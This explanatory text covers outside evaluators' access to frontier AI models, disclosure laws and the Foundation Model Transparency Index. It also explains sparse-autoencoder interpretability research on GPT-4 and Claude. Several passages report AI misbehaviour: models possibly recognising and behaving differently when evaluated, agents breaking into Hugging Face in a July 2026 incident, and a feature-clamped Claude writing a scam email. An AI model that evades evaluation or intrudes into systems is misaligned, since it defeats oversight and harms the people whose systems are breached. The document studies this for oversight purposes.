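METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a larger exercise, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models. This included the models' raw chains of thought, the text that a model writes while working on a problem. Customers often see only a summary of this text. METR learned more from the raw text than it would have from final answers, but reading what a model writes is different from inspecting its activations. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over its report.

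The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also gets access that customers don't have. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) covers pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic explained in an October 2026 assessment that the Institute had tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, that July with the safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Testers can then see what the model does when no safeguard stops it, which deals with one of the difficulties that Casper and colleagues raised.

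Testing a finished model can still come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Companies also use models internally long before release, and the danger depends partly on how closely they supervise them. Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that models may recognise when they are being evaluated. It wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it hopes to do this work itself, but its point about timing holds whoever does the evaluating.

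In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison because a bank can't remove its regulator, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also considered METR too small for the job and too close to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. It also states that AI companies have given it access to models and let it use them for free.

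These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they don't show that its findings are wrong. An evaluator with limited independence and a lot of access may still discover more than a fully independent one that can only send prompts. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) shares some of the concern, warning that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results.

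Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had started work. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic couldn't veto their conclusions. Anthropic could, however, require them to remove sensitive information.

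METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table describing the missing evidence as far as it could. Readers have to trust METR's interpretation of the details the table leaves out, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

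## How disclosure was measured and required by law, 2023 to 2026

Evaluators such as METR mostly depend on a company's consent, but a regulator can order the company to answer. Two regulators tried this with OpenAI in 2023, relying on older laws because neither the European Union nor the United States yet had one written for chat models. Since then, researchers have measured how much developers publish, and the EU, California and New York have passed laws that require some disclosures.

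### What regulators had to ask in 2023

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted after a bug on 20 March 2023 let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante enforces the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which covers information about identifiable people. Text from the web contains a lot of this information, so the law applies to training data as well as users' accounts.

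On 30 March, the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. On 4 April, the Garante sent OpenAI a list of questions, beginning with how ChatGPT worked.

The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* set nine conditions for OpenAI. Some covered children's access and how people could object to the use of their data. Another required a public notice explaining how OpenAI used personal data in training and "the logic underlying the processing". OpenAI published a notice and new forms, and the Garante let ChatGPT return, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

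OpenAI's fuller answers became public later, in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI had told the authority that over 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources, primarily Common Crawl for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that the rest was licensed or produced in-house. The GPT-4 report had mentioned public and licensed data without giving proportions, so the Italian inquiry added to what outsiders knew. But OpenAI defined "public" as freely and openly available on the internet, which includes a great deal of copyrighted text, and the decision doesn't give the number of tokens.

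The same decision fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because the company couldn't show that it had identified a legal basis for training on personal data before it started. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision in March 2026 because OpenAI had acquired a recognised Irish base in February 2024, while the case was still open, and the Garante should then have passed the case to the Irish authority. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. The decision was the most informative official account of GPT-4's training data, and it no longer has legal force. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Garante had already removed it from its website by the time of the annulment, though copies remain elsewhere.

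In July 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information. Reuters' *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023) reported that the agency was investigating whether the company had put people's reputations and data at risk. CIO Dive counted 49 multipart requests in the demand. The FTC asked for a detailed description of the data behind every large language model since mid-2020, including how OpenAI had obtained it and what kinds of content it contained. It also asked how OpenAI trained the models, who trained them and what part human feedback played, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. OpenAI had already disclosed much of this voluntarily for GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

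The public knows these questions only because The Washington Post published a leaked copy. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* explains that the investigation was supposed to be confidential. Some politicians doubted that the FTC should be asking them. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), Senator Ted Cruz asked the agency about its authority over AI and whether it planned to evaluate training data.

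The FTC does not appear to have published OpenAI's answers or any result. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency sent new demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, this time over recent safety incidents.

### Scoring what developers publish

Each of these inquiries concerned one company. In October 2023, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compares developers. Foundation models are large models with many uses, and they include chat models and image generators.

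The Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. One of the original indicators was whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour, such as writing and rating answers, and a current one is whether it discloses the amount of compute in the final training run. Two members of the Index team score each indicator independently and discuss any disagreement, and the company can then respond. In 2025, the scorers agreed 89.4% of the time (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

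| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Who gathered the information | The Index team | The companies | Seven companies; the Index team for the other six |
| Indicators | Original 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 revised, 55 new |

The 2025 average often appears as 40, as in the paper's abstract. No later edition seems to have come out by early December 2026.

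The average hides an enormous range. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. The facts that developers most often withheld were largely the ones that had disappeared from OpenAI's reports by 2023:

| Information about the flagship model | Companies disclosing it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
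| Main sources of licensed data | 1 (IBM) |
| Compute for the final training run | 2 (IBM, Writer) |
| Cost of building the model | 2 (IBM, Writer) |
| Amount of training data | 5 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta, Writer) |
| Detailed architecture | 5 |
| Terms of use | 13 |

OpenAI's entry, its 2025 model o3, received no points for training data properties, compute or basic model information. Most of its 35 points came from areas such as usage policies, risk testing and safeguards. Each indicator counts equally, so naming the company whose computers trained the model earns as many points as revealing how much text went into it. A score of 35 therefore doesn't mean that an outsider can learn roughly a third of what they might want to know.

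Companies that release their models' weights can still score poorly. Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download, scored 26 and 32, while Writer, which sells a closed model to businesses, scored 72.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks. This is plausible, although Amazon also sells to businesses and scored only 39. IBM's score shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI could do the same without harming its business, because IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost only $10 million in total, and IBM probably had less of a technical lead to protect.

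### Did transparency really fall in 2025?

The averages suggest that developers became much more open in 2024 and then more secretive. The changes in method make this hard to establish.

In 2023, the Index team searched for information that companies had already published. In 2024, it asked companies to submit reports, which it then made public. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of the 21-point rise therefore came from new disclosures that companies made because the researchers asked. Some of the new information was rather thin. For instance, several companies gained points by clarifying that they did not use human labour to create training data.

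For 2025, the team changed most of the indicators and made some of them stricter. A company could previously earn a point for a vague description of its model's capabilities, such as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for. The same documents could therefore earn fewer points than a year earlier, a caveat Stanford University (2025) included when it announced the fall from 58 to 40.

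The mix of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney appeared for the first time and averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic and Mistral had submitted reports in 2024 but left the Index team to prepare them in 2025. Lower participation probably affected scores, because discussions with companies after the first round of scoring raised the average by almost ten points.

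Some of the decline was still real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ operations, along with figures for energy and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Stricter wording is unlikely to explain drops that large, since Amazon lost only two points under the same rules. The safest conclusion is that a few companies became clearly more secretive, but the 17-point drop overstates the change across the industry.

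### A threshold that outsiders can't check

Missing numbers become a practical problem when a law depends on them. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At six operations per weight per token, GPT-3's published figures give:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³

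That is about 3% of the threshold. It also matches the compute that OpenAI reported for GPT-3 almost exactly.

Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for GPT-4. If an outsider knows only that a model has between 100 billion and 1 trillion weights, all used for every token, and was trained on between 1 and 10 trillion tokens, the estimate ranges from 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That range runs from far below the threshold to six times the threshold.

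Outsiders can also estimate compute from the hardware and the running time. DeepSeek did not disclose the total for its R1 model, but it did disclose the hardware and how long the final training run took. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time gives an upper limit, which can be reduced to an estimate by guessing how busy the chips were. Outsiders can't do this either if a company withholds both the hardware and the running time. Wan and colleagues point out that the models thought to have used the most compute are the ones whose developers say the least about it.

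The EU makes developers calculate whether their models meet its compute threshold. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it doesn't pose one. This flexibility is useful because compute is a crude measure of capability. For example, raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to the larger GPT-3.

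### What the EU requires, and who sees it

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document much of what OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report, but most of that documentation isn't made public. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request it. Companies that build products on a model get a shorter version, subject to protection for trade secrets.

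| Information | Public | AI Office, on request | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A summary | Type, origin, selection and amount | Type and origin, where applicable |
| Architecture and number of weights | Not required | Yes | Yes |
| Training compute and energy use | Not required | Yes | Not required |
| Training and testing methods, with results | Not required | Yes | Enough to understand the model's abilities and limits |

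Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including with deliberate attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must protect the weights and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk don't have to prepare the two sets of documentation, but they must still publish the data summary and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

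Outsiders gain most from the public summary. In the AI Office's template, developers name large public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they collected text from, ranked by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer. A newspaper could use the list to find out whether its site was a major source.

The summary is much less useful for estimating compute. For text, the template's middle size category runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range. For a model with 175 billion weights, training compute could be anywhere from about 10²¹ operations to just over the EU's threshold.

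These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A later amendment, the Digital Omnibus, did not delay this. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties are separate from the ones for general-purpose models.

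Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice written by independent experts. When Wan and colleagues published the Index, seven of its 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed the whole code. xAI had signed part of it, and Meta, Midjourney, Alibaba, DeepSeek and AI21 Labs had not signed. The code encourages companies to consider publishing what they document for the AI Office but can't require them to publish it.

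Signatories scored 11.2 points higher on the Index than the others. This isn't evidence that the code made them more open, because it appeared halfway through the scoring. Wan and colleagues did find one probable effect on what companies write. Google added harmful manipulation to its published safety framework, matching a category of systemic risk in the code. (One of the Index's leaders, Rishi Bommasani, was also an author of the code.)

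### California and New York

California has two disclosure laws, both in force since 1 January 2026. One, AB 2013, requires developers to post a summary of the training data for any generative AI system they have released to Californians since the start of 2022. The summary must give the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds of data and the period of collection. It must also state whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data (data generated by another model).

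AB 2013 requires developers to disclose some of the information that the Index found companies rarely shared, but only at a high level. For example, a developer can give the number of data points as a general range, and the law doesn't prescribe a detailed form like the EU's template. A company can therefore write an accurate disclosure that contains very little useful information. Even so, xAI sued California in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

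SB 53 concerns the most powerful models and the worst harms, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold and more than 300 times GPT-3's compute. Developers of such models must publish a short report with each new one, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must do more:

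- They publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and how they protect unreleased weights from theft.
- With each new model, they publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.
- They send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company.

All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

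Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. This was probably a modest change for Anthropic, which already disclosed its risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which it would take further precautions or hold back a model. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index disclosed such thresholds. The law's requirement to publish assessments with each new model could matter more, because only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI met the Index's standard for testing risks before release and reporting the results at release. Google, Meta and xAI did not.

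New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows much of SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so companies did not have to file anything under it in 2026.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to publish a model's number of weights or the exact amount of training compute. If a company treats a model as covered, outsiders can infer that it presumably took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. This is only a hint, because a company can also follow the rules voluntarily for a smaller model.

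### Publishing or reporting in confidence

Much of this information goes to officials rather than the public. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, reviewed what 13 organisations had published about the effects of their models. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour disclosure "behind closed doors", and that this can't create the same trust and accountability as public information.

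It found that the leading companies had made significant progress in sharing how people use their models, and that the public now has more data than ever on usage and possible effects on jobs. The leaders made only moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations, and other companies made limited progress. Developers report how much child sexual abuse material they detect, but nobody outside the companies knows how common other kinds of misuse are.

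Confidential reporting has advantages. A regulator that receives the number of weights and the amount of data can check a company's compute calculation without revealing either number to competitors. It can also learn about security flaws without publishing details that could help attackers. Companies may report incidents more candidly if the reports aren't made public. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law for reasons like these, and its emergency office will instead publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027.

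When companies report only to a regulator, outsiders can't tell whether the regulator is doing its job. If the AI Office accepted a mistaken calculation that put a model just below 10²⁵ operations, no researcher or journalist would have the numbers to notice. Anyone can read what OpenAI told the Garante about Common Crawl in its 2023 inquiry, because the Garante included it in a published decision. OpenAI's answers to the FTC's inquiry that year may have been far more detailed, but no one outside the agency has been able to use them.

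Companies also have a stronger case for keeping some facts confidential than others. The filters and proportions used to turn web pages into a good training set are valuable to rivals and of little use to most customers. But buyers and researchers need to know how much a model's training data overlaps with its test questions to interpret the scores that companies advertise. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed this overlap in 2025, and neither the EU nor California specifically requires companies to include it in their data summaries. A rough figure for training compute would also help outsiders check which rules apply, and it would reveal much less than the exact size of the model and its dataset.

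Companies' claims that secrecy is necessary deserve some scepticism. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index described how they protect their weights from theft, despite the common argument that describing security measures would weaken them. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

### What the laws don't ask anyone to explain

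All these laws concern facts that a developer has or can find out by testing, and none requires the developer to explain how a model's weights produce a particular answer.

The AI Act's technical documentation requirements come closest to requiring an explanation of what a model's weights do. Developers must describe the model's design, what it is "designed to optimise for" and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". A company could state the relevance of each weight in a credit-scoring formula with five weights. For a model with 175 billion, it can describe the training objective and the broad role of each kind of layer, but nobody can say what each weight does, a limit that the words "as applicable" allow for.

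The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision, such as whether a score led a bank to refuse a loan, but it doesn't have to cover how the score was computed.

The Garante faced the same limit in 2023. One of its conditions was that OpenAI let people have false statements about them corrected, or their data erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI replied that it corrected mistakes where it could, for example by fine-tuning. Where that wasn't enough, it cited the model's technical complexity and said it kept the person's information out of answers altogether. Neither remedy required OpenAI to know which weights had produced the false statement.

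## Finding concepts inside chat models, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, teams at OpenAI and Anthropic automated part of the work researchers had been doing by hand on small models. They also extended that work to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which people were using every day.

### GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2

OpenAI's first attempt, in May 2023, was to give the job of interpreting neurons to another model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 in a three-step procedure:

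1. GPT-4 read passages marked with how strongly one neuron responded to each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then predicted from this description alone how strongly the neuron would respond to each token in other passages.
3. A program compared the predictions with the neuron's real activations. The score depended on how well the two correlated, with 1 for a perfect match.

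The team ran this on all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same name, the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, got a description that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Cammarata's later essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that neurons in newer models are far easier to understand, puts the share of interpretable neurons in this project at about 1.7% by its most generous measure.

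Some low scores probably arose because GPT-4 missed a pattern, and others because the neuron had no simple pattern to find. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, or when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its first description, but people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. The method also worked worse on larger models.

High scores could be misleading too. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) give the example of a neuron that responded to the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description covering every use of "stop" was too broad but still scored well, because the test passages were a mixture of the neuron's strongest responses and random text, and other uses of "stop" are rare in both.

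*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same descriptions more strictly, checking whether each neuron responded to all texts about the stated concept and no others, and whether it affected how the model handled that concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect.

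The score also didn't measure a neuron's effect on the rest of the network. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. Later layers might use it to capitalize the next word or to count sentences. The explanation "responds to full stops" would get the same score in both cases.

### Looking for a better unit than the neuron

If the superposition hypothesis is right, even a perfect explainer couldn't describe most neurons briefly. Researchers at Anthropic therefore looked for units other than neurons to explain.

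Bricken, Templeton and colleagues first tried to train models without superposition, as they report in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They went as far as allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible, but the neurons still had several meanings.

Suppose a model has a single neuron, either on or off, and there are four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only for the first kind, the model predicts that kind perfectly but splits its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average prediction error is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for the first two kinds, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the error is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training a model to predict text therefore favours the neuron with two meanings.

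Bricken and colleagues then turned to searching an ordinary model's activations for feature directions, an approach called dictionary learning. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. It has an encoder, a decoder and a loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce:

encoder: f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

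decoder: x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

- **x** is the list of activations from the language model, with one number per neuron.
- **W_e** is the encoder matrix, which has a row for each of the *n* features. Multiplying it by the activations gives a reading for each feature.
- **b_d** is a fixed list of numbers that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. **b_e** raises or lowers each feature's reading by a fixed amount.
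- **ReLU** replaces negative readings with zero.
- **f** is the resulting list of feature activations, f₁ to fₙ. Most of them should be zero.
- **W_d** is the decoder matrix. Each of its columns is one feature's direction, an arrow of length 1.
- **x̂** is the reconstruction, and **‖x − x̂‖²** is its squared distance from the real activations.
- **λ** is a number the researchers choose. It sets how heavily the loss penalises active features.

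The layer described earlier, with two neurons and three features (French, music and dates), is small enough to work through by hand. The arrow for French is (1, 0), the one for music is (−0.5, 0.87) and the one for dates is (−0.5, −0.87). In this example, the encoder uses the same three arrows as the decoder, b_d and b_e are both zero, and λ is 0.1.

A French text with no music or dates gives the activations x = (1, 0). As before, the readings after the threshold are 1, 0 and 0. The decoder then multiplies the French arrow by 1 and gets (1, 0) back. Other feature activations would have given these losses:

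| French, music, dates | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95, 0, 0 | (0.95, 0) | 0.0025 | 0.095 | 0.0975 |

The second row reconstructs the activations as well as the first, although the text has nothing to do with music or dates. With more features than neurons, there are always many such solutions, and the penalty steers training toward the one with few active features. The last row shows shrinkage, a side effect of the penalty. Setting the French feature 5% too low gives a slightly lower loss than the correct value, so this kind of autoencoder systematically underestimates feature values.

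In a real model, nobody knows the arrows in advance. The autoencoder starts with random ones, and gradient descent adjusts them over billions of activations. The resulting features have no names, so a person or another model has to look at the texts that activate each one and work out what they have in common.

### Features against neurons in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues tried this on a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

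One of those features responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the tokens in the training text were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron responded to Arabic script in a similar way, and the neuron that correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

The researchers had picked this feature because it was easy to check. For a fairer comparison, one of them rated a sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, because a neuron with several meanings can seem to have only one if judged by its strongest activations alone. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale up to 14 where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. A rating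 of 0 meant the rater couldn't guess what a neuron represented.

These ratings came from a single person on the team, but an automated test supported them. Anthropic's Claude described features and neurons from the texts that activated them, then judged whether each would make a given token more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

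The autoencoder might also have been finding patterns in the training text instead of anything the model had learned. To test this, the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained a new autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the new features responded to a single token, and the researchers found the others hard to interpret. Training had therefore given the original model's activations a structure that did not come from the text alone.

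Measuring how much of the layer the dictionary explained was harder. Replacing the layer's activations with the reconstructions harmed the model's predictions 21% as much as switching the layer off, so the features recovered 79% of what the layer contributes. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. These figures measure the quality of the reconstructions, which may rely on some features that have no clear meaning.

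Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, a separate team, did similar work at about the same time and published it as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024). Researchers had also found interpretable features in models with several layers. But nobody had yet tried the method on a model as large as the ones companies were selling.

### The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet

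In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, in the version customers were using at the time. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Anthropic did not disclose the model's size, so readers couldn't tell how large the dictionaries were relative to the model.

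Many of the features were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian, Greek and other languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Another responded to errors in computer code, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary English.

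These results showed what the features respond to, but not whether they affect what the model writes. To test that, Templeton and colleagues held a feature's activation at a chosen value while the model ran, which they called clamping. They set this value relative to the highest activation they had seen for that feature.

| Feature | Clamped to | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 × maximum | Described itself as the bridge |
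| Errors in code | 3 × maximum | Produced an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 × maximum | Gave the result that faulty code would have had without the fault |
| Functions that add | 5 × maximum | Answered 3 when asked for the output of code that multiplies 1 by 2 |
| Scam emails | 10 × maximum | Wrote a scam email instead of refusing |

These are good causal tests because the researchers named the features by looking at the texts that activate them, then clamped them in conversations about something else. If "Golden Gate Bridge" had been the wrong name, they would have had no reason to expect that clamping the feature would make Claude start talking about the bridge.

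But no ordinary text activates a feature at ten times its maximum. The experiment shows that pushing the activations far in one direction makes Claude talk about the bridge, but it doesn't show what the feature does at normal strength. Switching features off is a better test of that. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". They then set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". The two features with the largest effects represented sadness and a wish to be alone.

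The dictionaries also had features for deception, biological weapons and flattery. These were relevant to AI safety, but the researchers warned against concluding much from their presence, since a model needs some representation of lying to understand a story about a liar. When people asked Claude about itself, the active features included ones for ghosts and for AI becoming self-aware. The same caution applies to treating these as evidence of consciousness, because a model might use them to tell a user that it has no emotions.

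Even the largest dictionary was clearly incomplete. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it occurred in the text. As a rough rule, a dictionary needs about a billion working features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

The model may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City. Even so, Templeton and colleagues thought their list of features was probably orders of magnitude too short. With existing methods, finding all the features in every layer would have taken much more computing power than training Claude.

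### Sixteen million features in GPT-4

The following month, OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues had trained it on 40 billion tokens, using activations taken five sixths of the way through the model.

They replaced the penalty on active features with a simpler rule, which keeps only the *k* largest of the encoder's readings and sets the rest to zero. In the example with French text, keeping the single largest reading gives exactly 1, 0 and 0. Without the penalty, the loss is just the reconstruction error, so understating a feature no longer lowers the loss, and the shrinkage disappears.

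Gao and colleagues also measured how much worse GPT-4 performed when it ran on the reconstructions instead of its own activations. By the measure that Bricken and colleagues had used, the dictionary recovered 98.2% of the performance the model loses when its activations at that point are all set to zero. This is an easy standard, because setting the whole residual stream to zero ruins the model's predictions, and even a poor reconstruction does much less damage.

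They therefore asked how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstructions. It would take about 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4, even though the activations had passed through the dictionary at only one point. The features captured much of what GPT-4 had learned, but they missed the part that had taken most of its training compute.

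That test does not depend on whether anyone understands the features. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) called them "oft-interpretable", but Gao and colleagues acknowledged that many features, especially in GPT-4, still responded to unrelated things.

In a stricter test on GPT-2 small, they wrote a simple rule for each feature, based on the phrases that activated it, and replaced the feature's real activations with the rule's predictions. The model still predicted text better than a method that looks only at the current token, which is a very weak baseline. The rules could capture only simple patterns of words, so better descriptions would probably have improved the result. But a language model writing such descriptions would also have to predict every feature's activation on every token. Bricken and colleagues had estimated that doing this for 100,000 features would cost between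 $12,500 and $25,000 for a single passage of 4,096 tokens.

### What goes wrong with the dictionaries

Some dictionary entries, called dead features, stop responding to any input during training. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature counted as dead if it stayed inactive on 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left only about 12 million working features out of 34 million. Gao and colleagues got the share down to 7% in GPT-4, partly by starting the encoder and decoder with matching directions. That left about 15 million working features, more than in Claude's dictionary of 34 million. Dead features waste computing power, but researchers can detect them easily and won't be misled if they count them.

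One feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower features in a larger one. One San Francisco feature in Claude's smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Splitting can be useful, as when a feature for "bank" divides into one for finance and one for rivers. But because the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary, researchers can't use it to count the concepts in a model.

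In absorption, a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a broader feature would otherwise cover. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that doesn't respond to "short", because a separate feature for the word "short" already encodes that it starts with S.

The penalty on active features encourages this. Suppose that "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" are two arrows at right angles, and that both should have a value of 1 on the word *short*. If the autoencoder uses both features, the penalty is 2λ. If it instead tilts the "short" arrow halfway towards the other one, that feature alone can reproduce the activations with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is equally good, but the "starts with S" feature no longer activates on *short*.

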